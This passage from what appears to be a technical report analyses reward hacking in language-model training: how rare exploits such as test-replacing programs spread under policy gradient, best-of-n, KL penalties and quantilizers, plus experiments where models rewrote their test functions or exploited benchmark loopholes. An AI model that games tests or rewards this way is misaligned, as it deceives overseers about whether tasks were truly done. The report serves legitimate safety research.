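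Natural policy gradient does follow the formula. In this one-prompt setting, and without a penalty, its policy at time t is exactly the KL-regularised optimum with β = 1/t. Chi and colleagues explain the connection by showing that each natural policy gradient update solves a small KL-penalised problem, with the penalty measured from the current policy.

Soft best-of-n approximates the KL-regularised optimum by sampling. It draws n outputs and picks one at random, favouring those with higher rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the gap between the resulting distribution and the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a rare exploit, though, the approximation can be poor unless n is very large. No method that chooses among n samples can return the exploit more often than it appears among them, so with n = 16 the probability of returning it stays below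 sixteen in a million whatever β is. At β = 0.05, matching the optimum's 99.8 per cent probability would take several million samples.

### How the methods compare

The table gives the point at which each method brings the exploit to a probability of one half.

| Method | Setting that brings the exploit to one half | p0 = 1 in 1,000 | p0 = 1 in a million | p0 = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
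| Ordinary policy gradient | time ≈ 1/(2p0) | 506 | about 500,000 | about 500 million |
| Best-of-n sampling | n ≈ 0.69/p0 | 693 | about 693,000 | about 693 million |
| Natural policy gradient | time ≈ ln(1/p0) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| KL-regularised optimum | β ≈ 1/ln(1/p0) | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.048 |

The rows use different units, so we can't conclude that natural policy gradient is 36,000 times faster. A unit of time under natural policy gradient isn't the same as one under ordinary policy gradient, n is a number of outputs, and β is a penalty that has to fall for the exploit to spread. We can compare only how each row depends on p0. If the exploit is a thousand times rarer, ordinary policy gradient needs about a thousand times as much time and best-of-n needs about a thousand times as many outputs, but natural policy gradient needs only 6.9 more units of time.

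All four rows also assume that the exploit is the only output that passes. In the running example, a fifth of the programs pass honestly and get the same reward of 1 as the exploit. Natural policy gradient and the KL-regularised optimum multiply the probabilities of the honest solutions and the exploit by the same factor, and so does best-of-n if it breaks ties at random. Honest solutions would therefore remain 200,000 times as likely as the exploit, so the exploit's probability could not rise above five in a million. Reaching rare outputs quickly is dangerous when the exploit earns more than the alternatives, or when no honest output passes.

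### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a method in 2015 that explicitly limits how much more likely any output can become. A *quantilizer* takes a base policy and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked outputs that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and samples from those in the same proportions as the base policy. With q = 0.01, it samples from the highest-scoring 1 per cent of what the base policy would produce. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches pure maximisation, and at q = 1 it is the base policy.

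Taylor was concerned that a reward may leave out something its designers care about. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without taking into account whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer guarantees that no set of outputs becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. The outputs it keeps have a total probability of q under the base policy, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. An output on the boundary gets less if only part of it falls inside the top fraction, and everything below the boundary gets zero. Every output therefore has at most 1/q times its original probability, and adding these limits over a set gives the same limit for the set.

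If an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that to at most one in 10,000, however high the exploit's reward is. The probability could reach one half only if q were two in a million or lower.

The limit on probabilities also limits expected harm. If the base policy's outputs cause some average amount of harm that the proxy reward leaves out, the quantilizer's outputs cause at most 1/q times as much on average. MIRI's announcement gives the example of q = 0.1, where the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base policy. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes Taylor's result that, for someone who knows only the base policy's average harm and not which outputs cause it, no strategy with the same average proxy reward as the quantilizer has a better worst case.

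Best-of-n has a similar limit, since the chance that any of n outputs is an exploit is at most n·p0. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 both cap the increase at a factor of 100. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL-regularised optimum caps it at exp(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05. A cap of 100 would require β to be at least 0.22.

This protection can reduce a quantilizer's performance, because it limits rare *good* outputs in the same way as exploits. Suppose a model finds an honest solution to a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer solves the problem only 1 per cent of the time. Setting q to 0.0002 would raise the success rate to 50 per cent, but it would also raise the exploit's probability from one in a million under the base policy to one in 200. In the running example, where a fifth of programs pass honestly, performance doesn't suffer.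 A quantilizer with q = 0.2 always returns a passing program and returns the exploit five times in a million. The method works well when good outputs are much more common than exploits, and badly when the task requires something the base policy almost never does.

MIRI names the choice of base distribution and repeated decisions as further limits. If the base policy already causes serious harm fairly often, limiting the increase to tenfold gives little protection. The factor can also apply at every decision, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes ten decisions in a row can make a particular sequence of choices 10¹⁰ times as likely. Ranking complete outputs would be much safer than ranking the options at each step when an exploit takes several unlikely steps.

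Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the error. It applies when the true reward can fall far below the proxy reward but can exceed it by no more than a fixed amount. If the true reward can instead exceed the proxy without limit but fall only a fixed amount below it, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the base policy or maximizing the proxy, not from a quantilizer between the two. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. The proxy reward for the test-replacing program is too high, so the guarantee covers this case.

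Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations, and the results were mixed. In one task, a one-legged robot was meant to keep moving without falling over, but its proxy reward was for leaning forward. On all three tasks, the reinforcement learning agents scored well on the proxy but badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better. But compared with agents that simply imitated all the demonstrations, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the robot task did substantially better, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse.

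One of those two was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory provided a guarantee. Carey notes that the agents saw only samples from the base distribution and learned an approximation of the quantilizer, so the guarantee didn't strictly cover them. Too little data may also have been a problem, since the top 1 per cent of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

### Agents that plan

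All the methods so far start from outputs that a policy might sample. An agent that plans can put together an action it has never taken, because it can use a model of the world to estimate the result. Whether rarity still protects such an agent from reward errors is part of a long debate about what reward does to an agent.

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people shouldn't assume a trained agent will try to get reward. In policy gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, but doesn't make reward the agent's goal. Turner's example is an AI that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the habits that get rubbish into bins. The AI may later understand that it could get reward by pressing the button, but it has never been rewarded for thoughts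 about the button, so it has no particular reason to press it.

The argument is strong for rare exploits, because an output that the agent has never produced cannot generate an update of its own, however high its reward would have been. Turner contrasts this with value iteration, which keeps a table of estimated values for every situation and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead to them. If a huge reward exists far away, value iteration will eventually send the agent there. In Turner's example the reward is a drug, which the agent must end up taking whether or not it has tried it before. But the theorems that guarantee this require conditions that real agents don't meet. Turner points out that an agent that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself.

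Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Training selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making it their main aim.

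Critics reply that this describes only some agents. Suppose an agent proposes many plans, uses a learned model to predict the reward of each, and carries out the one with the highest prediction. Such an agent seems to optimise reward, or at least its estimate of reward. It can choose a plan that nobody has ever rewarded, because it ranks plans by predicted reward. Some critics add that people make their important decisions roughly this way, and that any highly capable AI would probably do so too. If they are right, Turner's argument does not cover the systems that people worry about most.

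The critics' point is strongest when the search can build a plan in stages. Suppose the exploit consists of six choices, each from ten equally likely options, so that a random plan has a one-in-a-million chance of being the exploit. Best-of-n sampling, which draws complete plans at random, needs about 693,000 plans for an even chance of finding it. But if the agent's estimates correctly show which option is best at each stage, it has to examine only 60 options. The number of options then grows with the logarithm of 1/p0, as the search does with natural policy gradient, so a thousandfold reduction in p0 adds only 30 more. If the estimates give no credit until the exploit is complete, the agent has to search a million plans again.

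The best reply on Turner's behalf also depends on the quality of the estimates. A planning agent usually consults a *learned* estimate of value, not the actual reward program. If the exploit never occurred in training, the estimate need not be high for it. An agent might know that its tests are easy to replace and still assign no value to replacing them. But a learned estimate can make new mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and a search for the highest estimate will tend to find plans where it is too high. A planner might therefore miss an exploit of the reward and find an error in its own estimate instead.

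In September 2023, Turner added a note to the essay to say it addresses *model-free* policy gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of the world. This concedes much of the critics' argument, though the original essay had already allowed that some reinforcement learning algorithm might produce agents that optimise reward. He had also said he expected the main lessons to carry over to agents that use such models.

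Turner has since defended the essay against a different objection, that language models now exploit their rewards quite often. He distinguishes an agent that tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake from one that finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. He argues that his claim was about the first kind of behaviour and that people have mostly observed the second. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce an agent that cares mainly about reward. But he now thinks such an agent is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in training and be reinforced.

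For a rare exploit, the agent's motive matters less than how it comes up with candidate actions. A program that replaces the tests does the same damage whether the model wanted a high reward or was looking for a way to make the tests pass. Turner's account of reinforcement explains why a model trained with policy gradient can fail to learn an exploit it never tries. This is much less reassuring for a model that works through possible approaches before it answers, because a search may find in a few steps what random sampling would produce once in a million attempts.

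## Why do results about optimal policies sound more alarming?

Several theorems have much more alarming implications than Proposition 2, the reassuring result for policy gradient. They concern how bad a policy can be when its proxy reward is the highest possible or close to it. In Proposition 2, a rarer exploit takes longer to matter, whereas in these theorems rarity can make an error more dangerous, because a reward can be badly wrong on a rare output and still look accurate on average. Calculations without a named source are again the report's own.

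### An accurate reward with a bad optimal policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward model's expected error with a policy's regret. The *expected error* is the average gap between the learned reward and the true reward on the model's training data, as a fraction of the true reward's range. The *regret* is how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. An *error-regret mismatch* occurs when a reward model has low expected error but a policy that is optimal for it has high regret.

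The running example contains such a mismatch. The tests are wrong only on programs that replace them, where they are off by 1 point. The starting policy writes such a program one time in a million, so the expected error under that policy is one millionth. A policy that always replaces the tests gets the maximum proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, so its regret is 1.

A policy that always solves the task honestly also gets the maximum proxy reward, but the definition of safety in Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper covers every optimal policy. For a permitted error ε and a regret limit L, a data distribution is safe if every reward model with expected error of at most ε leads only to optimal policies with regret below L. The distribution is therefore unsafe if even one such reward model has an optimal policy with regret of L or more.

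The first theorem shows that if the data distribution gives some probability to every possible output, then for any regret limit, a small enough expected error in the learned reward keeps regret within that limit. This is because the learned reward has to approach the true reward on every output, including rare ones, as the expected error shrinks.

The expected error ε has to be very small. For a single prompt, the sufficient condition reduces to ε < p_min·L/√2, where p_min is the probability of the least likely output. If p_min is one in a million and L is 0.1, ε must be below 0.00000007. For real text, this requirement can't be met in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are so many possible 100-token answers that the least likely one has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹. Fluri and colleagues show that their bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible, so a better proof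 could relax the requirement by at most that factor.

The negative result fixes ε first. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L and uses only outputs whose total probability in the data is below ε. Then a reward model can overrate just those outputs, make the bad policy optimal and still have an acceptable expected error. The summary's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be very rare in the data. If at least 1/ε bad policies share no outputs with one another, no data distribution is safe. At ε = 0.01, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer would be enough.

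A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The data are unsafe if, for every prompt, the starting policy gives a low enough probability to some bad answer. This is probably because choice probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so overrating a rare answer by 500 points adds barely more to the training error than overrating it by 5. But the optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor exponential in its reward, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. With β = 1, a lead of 13.8 points over all other answers raises a one-in-a-million answer to even odds.

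These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to produce it. Fluri's summary acknowledges this and adds that deep learning often does better than its worst case. It also says that nobody yet knows how many real failures this mismatch causes.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Fluri and colleagues allow the reward model to be wrong by any amount on a rare output. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty works can depend on how often very large errors occur under the base policy.

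A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Formally, that probability multiplied by exp(tx) goes to infinity for every t above zero. Financial returns and personal wealth are standard examples. All other distributions, including the normal distribution, are *light-tailed*.

Suppose that under the base policy the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of 1 or more. The average reward is then 2, and rewards above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs. A policy that raises their share to 1 per cent, and otherwise copies the base policy, earns about 20 points more on average, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.08 nats. Rewards above a million occur once in a trillion outputs, and raising their share to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 points, but with a KL divergence of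 only 0.00015 nats. By favouring sufficiently rare outputs, a policy can gain any number of points while keeping its KL divergence as close to zero as we like.

This works because the KL divergence needed to favour a rare output grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while in a heavy tail the reward grows faster than that. If the reward exceeded x with probability exp(−x) instead, a gain of 20 points would require a KL divergence of at least 17 nats.

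The gain in proxy reward can come almost entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that has barely moved from the base policy can't have a much higher true reward. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies therefore have an enormous proxy reward but about the same true reward as the base policy, which they call *catastrophic Goodhart*. Their informal account, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, notes that such a policy would behave like the base policy nearly all the time, so a developer who looked at a few samples might see nothing wrong.

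A reader of that account objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme rewards to learn such a policy, and that rewards that large should be easy to catch as outliers. The author had written that the problem would be impossible to notice, and he changed this to "difficult". He remained worried about future training methods in which people couldn't see the individual rewards. For ordinary policy gradient, though, the objection seems right, because a log of the largest rewards would reveal the exploit.

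Light tails give a much better result, but only if the error is also independent of the true reward. In that case, if the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises it without limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice. They describe a case in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, but varies only among mediocre outputs. The outputs with very high proxy rewards are then mostly mediocre ones with large positive errors, and the true reward stops improving.

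Other researchers also find that tails matter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and are more optimistic about light tails. In their formal setting, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the gap are light-tailed.

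### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two older reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model, Starling's rewards were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. Its rewards on random tokens were more ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have diverged from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gained less than 0.03 points of reward, which is far from catastrophic Goodhart. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

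Newer tests have had similar results. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that a normal curve fitted the top fifth of a Skywork reward model's scores well, but it tested this on only a handful of examples from a mathematics competition. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt, which allows a single reward model's tail to vary between prompts.

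Such estimates are easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examines scores from a toxicity classifier rather than a reward model. An apparent difference of 0.28 in the tail index, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is, fell to 0.009 when the sample grew from 2,000 prompts to 30,000. Scores that had looked heavy-tailed turned out to be light-tailed once Zhou corrected for the classifier's maximum score of 1.

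Reward hacking can also happen with light tails. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers per problem with six newer reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When they do, and scores are normally distributed, best-of-n improves at first but gets worse as n grows, because the highest of many scores depends more on the spread than on the average. If correct answers lead by 1 point on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, their formula puts the crossover at about 260 samples.

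### What a budget of one nat permits

Even without extreme rewards, a KL limit is a weak defence against a rare exploit. Raising an event's probability from p0 to q, while leaving the proportions of everything else unchanged, costs

q·ln(q/p0) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p0)) nats.

Setting this equal to 1 with p0 at one in a million gives q ≈ 0.095. With a total budget of one nat, the exploit can therefore rise to about 9.5 per cent of outputs, or 95,000 times its original probability.

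Best-of-6 uses almost the same KL budget. If no two outputs have the same reward, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is ln(n) − (n−1)/n nats, which is 0.96 for n = 6. But best-of-6 raises the exploit's probability only to about six in a million, because it makes all high-scoring outputs more likely, not just the exploit.

| Method | KL from the base policy | Exploit's probability | Highest probability possible at the same KL |
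|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6 | 0.96 nats | 6 in a million | 9.2% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 nats | 16 in a million | 16.5% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 nats | about 1 in 1,000 | 48% |

The KL figure alone is therefore a poor guide to how common a particular exploit has become. It limits the exploit's probability, but the limit tightens very slowly as the starting probability falls. With KL capped at one nat, an exploit that starts at one in a billion can reach 5.9 per cent. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million exploit stays below one in 1,000, KL would have to be capped at about 0.006 nats, which would leave little room for useful learning. A quantilizer avoids this weakness by capping the increase in each output's probability separately.

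How a policy uses its budget depends on the reward. In the running example, the best use of one nat is to make every passing program about 4.3 times as likely, which leaves the exploit's probability at 4.3 in a million. If only the exploit passes, the best use is to raise its probability to 9.5 per cent, the most that one nat allows.

### Base policies that overrate odd behaviour

A KL limit also depends on the base policy being trustworthy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a language model's base policy only imitates people and may give some probability to actions no person would take. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. A policy that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

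The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each program that predicts what people do, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then switches to maximising reward. Both fit past data equally well. If the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, and a policy can follow it indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 14 nats. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and the theorem's safe KL limit grows extraordinarily slowly.

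Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment because real language models are not ideal imitators. Mixtral-8x7B played a student talking with a teacher, which was a second policy trained from the same base model. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. With a total KL budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty exchange had a neutral score of 0.5 and continuing the silence added very little KL. With 10 nats, it said nothing some of the time.

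A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent in this way, so the base model probably gave the behaviour too high a probability. A language model used as a judge rated the original model's conversations above those of the 20-nat teachers in 89 per cent of comparisons. Making the conversations longer with the same total budget did not make silence less frequent, so the researchers advise developers to watch the total KL rather than the KL per token.

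The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, as its authors say, and silence was not an exploit with a known, tiny p0. But it shows that a small departure from a model trained to imitate people can be enough to produce a simple, strange behaviour. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help whenever plausible explanations of human behaviour conflict, but no one yet knows how to build a practical version.

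### End points and finite runs

The alarming theorems and Proposition 2 can all be true of the same training run. Suppose no honest program passes a task, and the policy initially produces an exploit with probability one in a million. The expected error is then one millionth, and the optimal policy always produces the exploit, as Fluri and colleagues warn. But in the two-output case, 1,000 units of ordinary policy gradient raise the exploit's probability only to 1.002 in a million, so the run stops long before it reaches the optimal policy.

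The results also fix different things in advance. Shang and colleagues show that, for any chosen training time, a sufficiently rare error is harmless for that long. Fluri and colleagues instead fix the permitted error and give the optimiser unlimited time. They show that a reward model can stay within that error and still make a disastrous mistake on a sufficiently rare output, which the optimiser may then find. Proposition 2 does not rule out harm from an answer that is rare in the reward model's training data but not under the policy.

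Catastrophic Goodhart requires unbounded rewards, so it can't occur with pass/fail tests. If a pass gives a reward of 1 and a fail gives 0, a policy that uses the exploit in 1 per cent of its outputs raises its average reward by at most 0.01. The exploit has to become common before it raises the average much, which takes time and makes it easier to notice. Rewards based on trading profits or game scores lack this protection. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping them can also cause errors, since a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to avoid the largest losses.

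Proposition 2 assumes a bounded reward and limited running time, which are the more realistic assumptions for pass/fail training, although its simplified policy is not. The warning from Fluri and colleagues matters most when no honest program passes, or when the optimiser is powerful enough to get near the optimum. When honest programs pass, they earn the same reward as the exploit, and the mismatch arises only because the definition counts every policy that ties for the highest reward.

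A pass/fail reward does not address the problem that Cohen and colleagues identify. If a base model gives strange shortcuts more probability than people would, p0 is higher than a survey of human-written programs would suggest, so the waiting time is shorter and reaching the exploit takes less KL divergence.

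## Does an honest solution keep a better-paid exploit out?

In most of the cases so far, the exploit was the only output that passed or earned the same reward as an honest solution, but an exploit can also earn more. Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests that a program passes, and the model's usual honest program passes eight out of ten. A program that replaces the tests earns 1 instead of 0.8, so the optimal policy always produces such a program. Ordinary policy gradient may still take much longer to reach that policy than it would if the honest program earned nothing.

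### How a mediocre output delays the best one

Shang and colleagues prove a theorem about this kind of competition, though for a different application. They consider a linear softmax policy with one best output, one output of mediocre reward and some bad outputs, trained with exact gradients. Policy gradient weights each output's advantage by its probability, so the logit of a common mediocre output rises faster than that of a rare excellent one, despite its smaller advantage. Meanwhile, the best output becomes less likely. Once the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre output, its rewards hardly vary, so the gradient almost vanishes and training stalls.

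Theorem 1 assumes that all feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The mediocre reward must be above zero, and the bad outputs must share a single reward of zero or less. If the mediocre reward is 0.8, the bad outputs must start with a total probability of between 4 and 8 per cent, which leaves more than 90 per cent for the mediocre output. The best output must also be rare. By this report's arithmetic, its initial probability p0 has to be just below one in a million when the best, mediocre and bad rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1.

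The theorem compares how long two training runs take to bring the average true reward close to its maximum. Training takes at least a constant times p0^(−14/13) if the mediocre output keeps its reward, and at most another constant times 1/p0 if the trainer gives that output the lowest reward instead. The difference grows without limit as p0 shrinks, so the mediocre output can delay the best one for an arbitrarily long time.

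However, the two bounds have similar exponents and very different constants, so with the same three rewards and a target average of 0.9, they don't guarantee any delay until p0 falls below about 10⁻⁷⁸ (again the report's own arithmetic). The theorem proves that long delays exist, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be for a one-in-a-million output.

A simulation by Shang and colleagues is better evidence that the effect occurs at ordinary probabilities. It has a best output with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and three bad ones with −1. The mediocre output starts at 50 per cent and the best one at 5, 10 or 15 per cent. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre output and stagnates, and the stagnation lasts longer when the best output starts out rarer. When the mediocre output's reward is changed to −1, the policy moves directly to the best output. Sampled gradients give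 similar results. The bad outputs together start with 35 to 45 per cent of the probability, well outside the theorem's conditions, so the effect seems to be more general than the proof. But even at 5 per cent, the best output starts out more common than the rare exploits that matter here.

### When the best-paid output is an exploit

Training depends only on the proxy reward, so the theorem still applies if its outputs are relabeled. Suppose the mediocre output is the honest program, with reward 0.8, and the highest-reward output is the exploit, with reward 1. The theorem then describes a *protective* delay, in which the policy settles on the honest program and the exploit becomes rarer. This reading is the report's own inference. Shang and colleagues call under-rewarding the mediocre output beneficial, but here it would remove the honest program as a competitor to the exploit.

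Another of this report's own calculations, with three outputs, shows how large the protection can be. The honest program starts with a probability of 20 per cent and has a reward of 0.8. The exploit starts at one in a million and has a reward of 1. A single failing output has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. All feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. As the honest program's probability rises, the exploit's falls to about one in 95 billion before it starts to recover. The exploit takes about 530 billion units of time to reach a probability of one half, compared with about 600,000 if the honest program had a reward of 0.

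This protection depends on the exploit having little in common with the honest program. Shang and colleagues show in an appendix that if the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, the best output's logit also rises as the mediocre output grows. Under some further conditions on the features, the best output then takes time on the order of 1/p0 to arrive, as if it had no competitor. If the features point in opposing directions, the delay is even longer, and the policy may never reach the best output. A program that solves most of a task and fakes the rest probably resembles an honest solution more than one that only replaces the tests does, so an honest solution is less likely to keep it out.

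GRPO can also weaken the protection if it samples the exploit. Suppose a group of 16 contains 15 honest programs with a reward of 0.8 and one exploit with a reward of 1. The exploit is only 0.19 above the group's average, but dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 3.9, the same as if the other 15 programs had failed. An exploit that earned 0.82 would also get 3.9. Under exact gradients, the exploit takes much longer to become common when the difference in reward is smaller. Under GRPO, the honest program can make the exploit less likely to be sampled, but it doesn't weaken the reinforcement the exploit gets when it is sampled.

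### Pass/fail tests pay both the same

With pass/fail tests, the exploit and the honest solution both earn a reward of 1, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses competition between equally rewarded outputs. It defines an output as correct if the checker accepts it, so its results also cover exploits that pass.

They first show that the training objective scores all accepted outputs equally. Once a policy produces only accepted outputs, no gradient changes its mixture of honest solutions and exploits. The final mixture depends on the path training took.

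Their next result is that the more common output tends to win. At each GRPO step, the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between two accepted outputs is

η · A⁺ · K · (π(y₁) − π(y₂)),

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage that accepted outputs share, and K is the number of rollouts. If y₁ is more common than y₂, the ratio moves further in its favour. Lochab and colleagues tested this on a small softmax policy with three accepted outputs, and the policy concentrated on the one that started out most likely. When the policy started out uniform, chance decided the winner.

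An honest solution that starts out 200,000 times as common as the exploit should therefore pull further ahead. In an exact-gradient version of the running example, with all failures treated as one output, the exploit's probability rises slightly to 1.25 in a million by the time honest solutions reach a probability of one half, then falls to 0.25 in a million when they reach 99 per cent (the report's own calculation). But the mechanism favours the honest solution only because it is more common, so if training on other prompts made the exploit the more common of the two, the exploit would start to pull ahead.

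The competition also weakens as the model learns to solve a prompt, because the shared advantage shrinks towards zero. Suppose honest solutions pass 99 per cent of the time and one rollout in a group of 16 is an exploit. In 86 per cent of such groups the other 15 all pass, so every rollout's advantage is zero, including the exploit's. On a prompt that the model can't solve, the exploit still gets the full advantage of 3.9. Equal reward therefore protects a policy well on problems it already solves but hardly at all on those it can't, so most of the risk in a mixed training set comes from the unsolved problems.

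### What happens when honest reward is scarce

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this kind of competition by giving two small models write access to the function that ran their tests. A program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test, whether or not the model had changed the tests. On medium and hard programming problems, both models first tried to change the tests and mostly failed, then returned to honest attempts. After about 25 steps, they tried again to change the tests and succeeded, and this behaviour dominated the rest of training. The pattern was the same across five random seeds.

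The models could rarely earn reward on these problems by solving them honestly. When the researchers trained the same models without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved only 15 per cent of the held-out problems in one attempt and Llama-3.2-3B only 7 per cent. When the researchers used easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to changing the tests, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did.

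The problems themselves might explain this difference, so Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to the exploit sooner. This is stronger evidence that honest solutions compete with the exploit, because the exploit stayed the same and only the reinforcement of honest solutions changed. But many rollouts were already trying to change the tests at the first step, so the result doesn't show that competition can hold back a one-in-a-million exploit.

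In two benchmarks, models exploited loopholes more often on harder tasks, without any further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), the exploit rate rose with difficulty for most of the five models in three puzzle games. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on standard tasks, but used them on 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of harder versions with the same loopholes. A harder task can therefore raise the exploit's starting probability as well as remove the honest solution that would compete with it. This conflicts with the idealised picture, which treats p0 and the honest success rate as separate quantities.

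The timing of cheating in *Countdown-Code* (2026) also fits the competition account. Two models began cheating when their true reward stopped rising, and two others began when it fell. The last two are weaker evidence, because cheating can itself lower the true reward.

### Prime Intellect's hidden keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a cheap way to vary the competition between an honest solution and an exploit. It is an unreviewed blog post from a company that offers hosted model training, and it also advertises free credits for similar experiments. The researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write short texts that met explicit conditions, such as using no commas and exactly five sentences. They secretly added a reward for a keyword such as "silver". The total reward was a weighted average of the visible task reward and the keyword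 reward, and each run had 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

They then varied the difficulty of the visible task and recorded when the keyword's reward reached half its maximum:

| Visible task | Reward on the visible task | Steps until the keyword reached one half |
|---|---|---|
| Must meet every condition | stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest condition counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Must meet any one condition | 1 from the start | 51 |
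| Average over all conditions | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Prime Intellect concludes that tasks of moderate difficulty are the most robust, because the model can still earn more reward by improving at the visible task. In another run, the researchers banned the letter "v", which should have discouraged the keyword "silver". Instead, the keyword spread further, which they attribute to the ban making the visible task harder.

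In the equal-reward analysis, a solved task gives the exploit almost no advantage. The result for easy tasks is different because the keyword adds a bonus. A text that meets all the conditions and also contains "silver" gets a higher reward than an honest text. When every text gets full marks on the visible task, only the keyword makes their rewards differ. Making tasks easy enough to solve therefore helps only if the exploit can't get a higher reward than an honest solution.

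The figures in the table are too uncertain to identify a precise optimum. The table gives one figure for each version and doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary. The two versions that improved steadily differ by 19 steps, almost as much as the 20 steps between the average over all conditions and the impossible task. The researchers also changed how the reward combined the conditions, so difficulty was not the only thing that varied.

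Another experiment used a prompt that asked only for a story about an ancient forest, so no other conditions competed with the keyword. "Midnight" initially appeared in 1.56 per cent of stories and took 18 steps to reach half of them. "Copper" started at 0.31 per cent and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 per cent and had reached 47.7 per cent by step 100.

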